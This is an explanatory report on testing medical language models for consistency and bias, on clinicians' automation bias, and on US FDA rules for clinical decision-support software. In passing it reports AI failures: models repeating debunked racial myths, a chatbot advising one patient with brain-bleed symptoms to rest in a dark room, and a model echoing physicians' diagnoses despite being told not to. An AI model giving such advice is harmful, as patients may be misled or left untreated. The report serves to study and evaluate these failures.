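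*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some doctors thought removing race from the eGFR calculation put politics ahead of science, while others thought it was unscientific to sort patients into "Black" and "not Black". The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists, has required the race-free calculation since July 2022. Since January 2023, hospitals have also had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula delayed, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

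Hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 candidates by June 2025, according to a HealthDay report on a 2026 study. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, says the average gain was 1.7 years and the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes in transplant care could explain part of that increase.

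The new formula is less accurate. It tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. Studies disagree about the size of the error. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* cites one team that found a modest bias after removing race and another that found a larger bias and poorer accuracy.

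Both teams suggested measuring cystatin C, a blood protein, because including race does not make estimates based on it more accurate. Race was apparently a proxy for something unmeasured that affects creatinine. In the notation above, race helped to predict GFR when $x$ contained only creatinine, age and sex, but not when $x$ contained cystatin C. So whether a personal characteristic is relevant can depend on which tests the patient has had.

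The task force could not decide from the data alone whether to keep race in the creatinine formula. It also had to weigh a small loss of accuracy against the harm of delaying Black patients' transplants. Other specialties have faced similar choices, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reported that a growing number had moved away from race-based tools.

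### Asking experts about each rewrite

Testers who don't want to rely on their own judgment could show clinicians the original case and the rewrite, and ask whether the right answer changes. This works for any kind of detail, including tone, and the clinicians can give reasons that others can check.

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) examined answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that Google introduced in 2023, to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. Physicians and health equity specialists judged whether the ideal answers to each pair would differ. The equity specialists said yes more often, so the choice of panel affects which cases end up in the test.

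Experts can also miss outdated medical ideas. Med-PaLM 2 recommended kidney formulas that included race, even though newer formulas had already replaced them, and most raters reported no bias. When the model repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists noticed.

There is little reason to trust a language model to do the labeling, though it would be cheaper. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), researchers told models to answer as a man, as a woman or as neither, then asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to a series of cases. A small Llama model called gender relevant in a third of neurology cases when answering as a man and in none when answering as a woman. GPT-4.1 gave the same rate, 16.7%, in every role. These percentages fit a sample of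 six neurology cases, so the difference between Llama's roles may be only two cases. A more basic problem is that in some specialties a model called gender "necessary" more often than "relevant", which is contradictory because anything necessary is also relevant.

### Following clinical guidelines

Guidelines avoid some of these problems because a professional body has already weighed the evidence and published its reasons. The Med-PaLM 2 raters would have learned from a guideline that the race-based kidney formula was out of date. Checking answers against a guideline could also expose the same error in other models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Omiye and colleagues, who asked four commercial models nine questions about racial myths in medicine, five times each. Every model repeated some debunked claims.

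But guidelines change, so a test based on them can go out of date. In 2019, a tester following common US practice would have expected the kidney patient's eligibility to change with his race. By late 2022, the tester would have had to mark that change as an error.

Guidelines also differ between countries. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 formula but leaves out the race factor, according to *CYSTATIN C*. A laboratory that follows this advice would report an eGFR of 17.9 for the man in the example whatever his race, while an American laboratory using the 2021 formula would report 19.1.

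Many details aren't covered by any rule. No kidney guideline, for example, covers typing errors or a frightened tone. Even for the race adjustment, it may have been unclear who was responsible. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action alleging that the United Network for Organ Sharing prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. The network answered that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores.

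### Watching whether physicians change their decisions

Testers can avoid asking about relevance by keeping only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same when the case was rewritten, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The researchers say this tests whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not, which is a more modest claim than that the rewrites are irrelevant.

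This method is the most practical of the three. Physicians make yes-or-no decisions about patients every day, and they agree on them fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study's physicians scored 0.79 on whether the patient should come in and 0.67 on whether the patient could manage at home. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, agreement on the same scale was generally poor.

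But getting the same yes-or-no answers doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge. A "yes" to a visit could mean a routine appointment or the emergency department, and a "yes" to a test could mean any test. Physicians would probably answer "yes" to both questions for the 24-year-old with sudden abdominal pain, whether the text described a woman or a man. The filter would keep the pair as a case in which sex makes no difference, although only the woman needs a pregnancy test.

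The method also can't detect a bias that physicians share. Suppose physicians send men with a certain complaint for a scan but tell women to rest. When the tester swaps the gender, the majority decision changes, and the filter discards the case. A model that learned the same bias from medical records would never be tested for it. A 2019 test would have discarded the kidney patient's case, because doctors who followed the formula would have changed their decision when his race was changed.

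If physicians undertreat men and women equally, the filter keeps the case and scores the undertreatment as correct. The study's gender figures have a related weakness. They show the physicians' majority decisions on the original cases as equally accurate for male and female patients, but only because those decisions define the right answer.

Many of the cases the filter removed were probably borderline, and a worried tone or a typing error is most likely to change a model's decision in such cases. Testing only on the remaining cases may therefore make a model look more consistent than it is.

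Each method misses different things, so testers would do best to combine them. Current guidelines can settle the details they cover, such as the use of race in estimating kidney function. For tone, housing and other details without a guideline, a mixed panel can label each rewrite and record its reasons. Testers can then check the labels against physicians' decisions. If most physicians change their decision after a supposedly irrelevant rewrite, testers should find out why before keeping or discarding the case.

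### Why a test also needs details that matter

A system that ignored all personal details would pass every test described so far. It would give a man and a woman the same advice, which is right for a sprained finger but could be fatal for sudden abdominal pain. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) warns that forcing a model to give positive answers at the same rate for every racial group can make it ignore medical facts that are more common in one group.

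Most tests of bias have not checked for this danger. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same. They then wrote eight new sets, mostly on law, work and offensive language. Half of the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently, and the other half for treating them alike. For example, a US synagogue is allowed to consider religion when it hires a director, but most employers are not.

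Their two scores carry over to pairs of medical cases:

$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{\text{correct changes}}{\text{pairs that should change}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness}=\frac{\text{correct changes}}{\text{correct changes}+\text{changes in pairs that should not change}}$$

Suppose that a tester has 100 pairs in which the advice should change and 100 in which it should not. Three imaginary systems might score as follows:

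| System | Correct changes (of 100) | Unwanted changes (of 100) | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores personal details | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |
| Reacts to almost everything | 95 | 60 | 95% | 61% |
| Tells the two apart | 90 | 5 | 90% | 95% |

A test with only irrelevant changes would measure the third column. The first system would rank best on it, even though that system misses every patient whose sex, age or weight should have changed the advice.

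The risk is real because developers train models to avoid bias. Wang and colleagues found that asking a model to correct its own bias can make it worse at recognizing real differences. The later study *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can often recognize these differences but default to treating groups equally. The researchers had ten models decide whether a difference between groups mattered before answering each question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, the questions concerned values, such as whether to increase a group's share of certain jobs, where the right answers are more debatable than in medicine. Giving a model the correct first decision also didn't always improve its final answer. A medical test should therefore score the advice itself, not just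 whether the system can explain that sex matters.

The fairest pairs apply the same edit to two cases, one where the advice should stay the same and one where it should change. Changing "man" to "woman" should not affect the advice on a sprained finger, but it should add a pregnancy test for the 24-year-old with abdominal pain. A system that always reacts to the word, or always ignores it, will fail at least one of these cases. Other pairs can change a medical fact. In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a patient's weight goes from 50 to 100 kilograms and the right first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In that study, the tested model proposed the change and an automated judge rated its plausibility. Clinicians should set the right answers for any test that determines whether patients may use a system.

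Cases where the answer should not change also need a comparison, because models react to rewording of any kind. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer in 14.9% of 919 exam-style cases, while a harmless paraphrase changed it in 14.1%. Without the paraphrase results, a reader might have attributed nearly all of the changes after the swap to gender.

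It also helps to include a detail that nobody could think relevant. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive treatment, then added that one had an odd case number and the other an even one. The models' choices did not shift systematically. Nobody could defend a response to case numbers as medical judgment, whereas a clinician may need to interpret a response to housing or tone. If clinicians still disagree about a detail after discussing it, the tester should leave it out of both halves and report the system's behavior on it separately.

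## Does a clinician's review catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's errors when they review its advice, but in recent trials physicians accepted many wrong suggestions, even after training in how to judge the AI's output. Much regulation relies on this review. In the US, for example, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*.

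Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning. The bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

### How often physicians follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

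*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

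The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the recommendations the second group received contained errors, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably closer to 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

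Showing the AI's sources should make its advice easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a research system, and could change their own.

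In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one citation supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The difference is large, although the numbers are small and misleading citations may have been more common on harder questions.

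A physician and an AI can make the same error independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 38.8% rate suggests that many of the shared errors would have happened anyway.

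The harm from automation bias also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

$$\text{harmful adoptions} = \text{share of AI suggestions that are wrong} \times \text{share of those that cause harm when followed}$$

In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Pathologists harmfully adopted the AI's error in 12 of those 120 (10%), or 0.2% of all observations.

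The balance was worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assessments, experts abandoned 38 correct judgments after wrong AI advice and corrected only 29 mistaken ones after right advice. Time pressure did not make them adopt wrong advice more often, but when they did adopt it, their estimates were less accurate under time pressure than without it.

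### What clinicians gain from AI, and what they add

On average, clinicians do better with AI than without it. An early exception was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that found no significant benefit from giving physicians ordinary access to GPT-4. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases but gave 70 US physicians a customized GPT-4. This version listed where its diagnoses and the physician's agreed or differed, and critiqued both sets of diagnoses.

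| Study | Clinicians | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 70 US physicians | 75% | 82–85% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 Spanish family physicians | 62.3% | 74.6% |

These substantial gains are evidence that AI improves clinicians' decisions, but they don't show that having clinicians review the AI's decisions improves them. In the first trial, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly above the physicians who used it, though the difference was not significant. The figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of cases. The physicians rejected some of its right answers along with its wrong ones.

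Written cases favor the AI, however, because somebody has already gathered the facts. In a clinic, a physician can examine the sore calf or ask about something the patient didn't think to mention. Clinicians can also correct a record when they know what happened. *For the record*, a review of AI-written notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there. In live pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

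The best evidence from real patients comes from a trial that enrolled 9,691 people at 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes during the visit. Experts who reviewed a sample of notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favored AI but was still not statistically significant.

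The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts, in which the AI flagged something in the notes as wrong or harmful. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6%. Since little of the advice was bad, the officers' main mistake was probably setting aside good advice. Training clinicians to be more skeptical could make that problem worse.

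### What makes review more effective

Warnings about particular cases can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families, with a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

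The researchers put the errors only into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had a good chance of spotting them. But an anxious tone might mislead all four models in the same way, and the light would then stay green despite the error.

Listing alternative diagnoses did poorly as a safeguard in an experiment that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each with no AI, a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points, while the other two formats brought no significant gain. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest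 that a list of five can seem complete and discourage people from considering others.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is uncertain. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't make errors easier to catch. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. In a separate randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

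A second opinion should also be independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians entered their own diagnoses before the AI answered. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's view. Such agreement can reassure a physician without adding evidence. Physicians also scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first, so having the clinician decide first is not clearly safer.

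Review therefore works best when the clinician has information that the AI lacks, enough time to use it, and some warning about which answers are doubtful. A nurse who approves a long queue of messages without speaking to the patients has little of this.

### Why one case can't reveal inconsistency

Even a careful reviewer sees one patient and one recommendation at a time. Suppose two patients have had the same cough for two weeks. One writes calmly, and the AI suggests a visit this week. The other writes frantically, and the AI suggests waiting a few more days. A nurse reviewing either case could reasonably approve the recommendation without knowing that the AI had advised the other patient differently.

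Suppose the AI recommends a visit for 70% of the calm patients with such a cough and 50% of the frantic ones. For every 100 frantic patients, 20 fewer get a visit than if they had written calmly. If a few of those 20 have pneumonia, their treatment will be delayed. Yet a clinician could have defended each recommendation on its own.

To notice the gap, someone has to compare many patients. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of messages needed in each group is about

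$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 50% at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a clinician would need 93 messages of each kind. For rates of 70% and 65%, the clinician would need about 1,400 of each. Few clinicians keep such a tally, and it could still mislead them because frantic patients may also be sicker. A consistency test avoids that problem by giving the AI the same case in both tones.

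The reviewer may also share the AI's weakness. A clinician usually reads the same message as the AI, and the physicians studied by Gourabathina and colleagues were somewhat less accurate when messages sounded emotional. That study did not have clinicians work with the models, and the trials described above did not test errors caused by irrelevant details, so we don't know how often a reviewer would catch such errors.

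A hospital could reveal some of these errors by running each message through the AI twice, once as written and once in neutral wording, and alerting the reviewer when the recommendations differ. It could also compare recommendations across groups of patients every month. These checks would add to the clinician's review, which can still catch advice that is plainly wrong for an individual patient.

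### Patients who use a chatbot alone

When a patient asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, no clinician reviews the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized experiment published in *Nature Medicine*. They registered their plan for the human experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

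The researchers gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
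|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Much of the models' knowledge did not make it into people's final answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but many people left it out of their final answer. A chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions on average. Only about a third of these were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

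In two of the conversations, people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person had no way of knowing about the first. Bean and colleagues could compare the advice only because they had both transcripts. They expect that models will have to become more consistent before the public can rely on them for medical advice.

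The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer chatbots may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. The participants were also not ill, and real fear or pain could make people more or less careful.

More consistent models would not have solved every problem in the study, because people also left out symptoms and misjudged the replies. Simulated patients hid much of this. When another language model played the patient, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the real participants across all groups. Its results for each scenario also poorly predicted those of real people. Consistency tests that use complete, model-written messages may likewise miss failures that occur when patients write their own.

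## Which medical AI tools does US device law cover?

US device law covers software that advises patients, analyzes medical images or supports urgent decisions, but it exempts much of the software that advises clinicians. A premarket consistency test could bind only the products that the FDA reviews, so it would not apply to the exempt software.

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by FDA staff, the act excludes software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying data. It also excludes some clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's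 care.

### The four criteria

CDS software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
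4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need the agency's permission to sell a product.

A language model that reads only typed text will usually meet the first criterion. It no longer meets it if a doctor can also upload a patient's phone picture of a rash, because the FDA counts any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image. A single blood sugar result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes it is a device.

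Under the second criterion, the FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of the information that the software uses. For example, software that predicts heart disease from genetic variants with no established relevance is a device. A high flip rate probably wouldn't turn exempt software into a device, though, because the criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to analyze. Someone could argue that a model whose advice changes with a patient's typing errors is also using information of no established relevance, but no maker intends it to analyze typing errors.

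Congress allowed the secretary of health and human services to bring exempt software back under device law by issuing an order, after public comment, finding that a software function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". Evidence of harmful flips might support such an order. However, the government would have to build a case against a particular function, whereas premarket review requires the company to show that its product is fit for sale.

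### One recommendation instead of a list

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. Covington, a law firm, notes that this seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one was appropriate. Software that gave a risk score for a particular disease was also a device.

The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment. It still holds that software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it won't enforce the device requirements. It gives pairs of examples to show how far this goes:

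| The FDA leaves alone | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | The same software if it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same software if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
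| Software that directs patients with chronic low back pain to either conservative treatment or a spine surgeon | Software that does this for sudden back pain after an injury |

Cooley describes software that makes a single recommendation as potentially exempt, but the FDA still considers it a device and has chosen not to enforce the device requirements against it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the result is the same for developers for now, but that the FDA can start enforcing those requirements later. Congress would not need to change the law.

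Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. If only one antibiotic is appropriate for a patient, software that recommends one drug for a calm message and another for a frantic one must be wrong at least once, whereas in a borderline case both answers might be defensible. A consistency test would therefore be unusually easy to interpret for these products, but the FDA has decided not to review them.

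### What independent review asks of a language model's maker

Whether clinicians really catch errors is a separate question from the fourth criterion, which depends on what the maker intends the software to enable them to do. The FDA recommends that the maker:

- state the software's purpose and the clinicians and patients it is for;
- identify the information it needs, including how to obtain it and how good it must be;
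- describe in plain language how the software works, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it;
- show the clinician the relevant facts about each patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, citing the risk of automation bias.

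Two of the agency's examples show that software can be a device even if it offers a long list of options. In the first, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. In the second, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It is also a device, because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

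A company that builds on a foundation model could easily state the product's purpose, but the other recommendations are harder to follow. The company may not know what data the foundation model was trained on. It can list symptoms and medical history as inputs, but the patient's tone can also affect the answer. The model's own explanation is little help because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

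Citing guidelines is probably the most practical solution. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a tool lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines behind them and shows how the patient's details match the criteria. A language model could present its advice similarly for a clinician to check. But this check wouldn't show whether the model would have cited a different guideline if the patient had written less anxiously.

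The maker could fill this gap by publishing consistency test results. The FDA already suggests that clinicians should be able to see where an algorithm's performance is "untested or highly variable" for some groups of patients. A flip rate for messages with many typing errors would be this kind of information, though the agency doesn't specifically ask for one.

The FDA made the fourth criterion easier to meet in 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger called the disclosure expectations the FDA seemed to set in 2022 "virtually impossible to meet". A company can now summarize its method at a level of detail that suits the clinician and start with the information that matters most for the decision. The FDA also accepts other approaches that allow independent review.

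The implications for language models are still unclear. The guidance mentions AI only as an example of a method a maker might describe, and Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. A company normally decides for itself whether its software is exempt. If it decides the software is exempt, the FDA doesn't review that decision before the product goes on sale.

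### Four products under the rules

| Product | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment suggester for clinicians | Exempt if it lists options and the clinician can review their basis | Giving one answer makes it a device, which the FDA may leave alone. Urgent use makes it a device that the FDA regulates |
| Symptom checker for patients | Device, though the FDA leaves some low-risk patient software alone | A revised FDA policy on device software |
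| Note-writing tool | Probably exempt if it only documents the visit | Adding a diagnosis or analyzing an image |
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | Unsettled | The company promoting it for diagnosis or treatment |

A tool that reads a patient's record and gives the doctor a ranked list of blood pressure drugs can be exempt from device law if the doctor can see which guidelines and patient details led to the ranking. If the tool names only one drug, it is a device but may qualify for enforcement discretion. If the company adds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the alarm is a device under active regulation. The FDA looks at each function separately, so one product can be partly exempt.

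A symptom checker can't be exempt as CDS because it makes recommendations to patients, however well it explains them. In earlier drafts of its guidance, the FDA proposed not to enforce the rules for some tools for patients and caregivers. It dropped that proposal from the final version in 2022, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) explained, and didn't restore it in 2026. Under other policies, the FDA still doesn't regulate some low-risk patient software. Covington hopes that a planned revision of one of these policies will clarify which symptom checkers qualify. A checker used to decide whether a man with a swollen calf should stay home would be hard to call low-risk.

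A note-writing tool that turns a recorded visit into a draft note makes no recommendation. According to Covington, the FDA has previously signaled that helping with clinical documentation counts as administrative support, which the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device, but the firm considers the status of some of these tools unclear. If a tool drafts a radiology report from the radiologist's own findings and adds a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, the FDA intends to use its discretion not to enforce device requirements. If the tool analyzes the scan itself, the FDA regulates it as a device.

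Note-writing tools can still be inconsistent in harmful ways. Suppose a tool records "sore, swollen calf" when the patient is calm but "worried about leg pain" when he is frantic. A doctor who reads the second note a week later may not think of a clot, even though the software never gave any advice.

The general chatbot is the hardest of the four to classify. Its answer about a swollen calf may be identical to a symptom checker's, but classification depends on intended use, and the company offers the chatbot for everything from cooking to computer code. A disclaimer that it isn't for medical use would help the company argue that it isn't a device, though advertising it as a way to find out what is wrong with you would weaken that argument. Covington notes that the FDA announced no new policy on health chatbots in its January guidance.

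Under its general wellness policy, the FDA leaves alone low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, including some that estimate blood pressure or blood sugar without piercing the skin. The maker can't intend them for diagnosis or treatment, and they can't prompt or guide a specific medical action. The policy would cover a chatbot's tips on getting more sleep, but not its advice to have a swollen leg examined today. Whether a product outside the policy is a device still depends on its intended use.

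The FDA can change which products count as devices by reinterpreting intended use. It had warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wearable, that its blood pressure feature was a device because measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. In January 2026, the agency revised its wellness policy to allow such measurements under certain conditions. The journalist Elise Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* that the FDA dropped the warning letter after Whoop changed the feature to meet those conditions.

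### TEMPO: reaching patients before authorization

Even some products that are clearly devices can now reach patients without premarket review. In January 2026, the FDA began accepting applications for a pilot program called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The program is tied to ACCESS, a Medicare model that pays health care providers to manage chronic conditions and rewards them for improving patients' health.

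FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US-based makers in each of four areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes;
- more advanced ones, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease;
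- chronic muscle and joint pain;
- depression and anxiety.

The agency may choose not to enforce the premarket authorization requirement for these makers. It may also set aside some rules for studies of unauthorized devices, including rules on informed consent and ethics review. Patients still have some protection because health care providers must obtain "enhanced consent" before using a TEMPO device, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

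In return, the makers collect and report data on how the device performs. The FDA suggests interim reports on harmful events and new risks, for example every six months. It expects each maker to apply for marketing authorization eventually. The waiver doesn't cover sales outside ACCESS.

In July 2026, FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* named Dexcom as the first participant. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

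| Company | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Monitors metabolism and nutrition, provides "AI insights" and helps screen for diabetes |
| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps manage high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Provides therapy for depression and anxiety by telephone, using an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Helps reduce anxiety and depression alongside therapy or medication |

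Unpacked is the clearest case of generative AI, which produces new text or speech. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes it as a generative AI device on the US market without FDA authorization. According to MedTech Dive, a clinician oversees the service, but patients talk to the AI. The FDA doesn't specify whether Dexcom's "AI insights" come from generative AI.

The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. It asks applicants for evidence that a device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to provide a benefit, along with performance goals and a plan for analyzing the results. Its list of information that applicants might provide doesn't include a consistency test.

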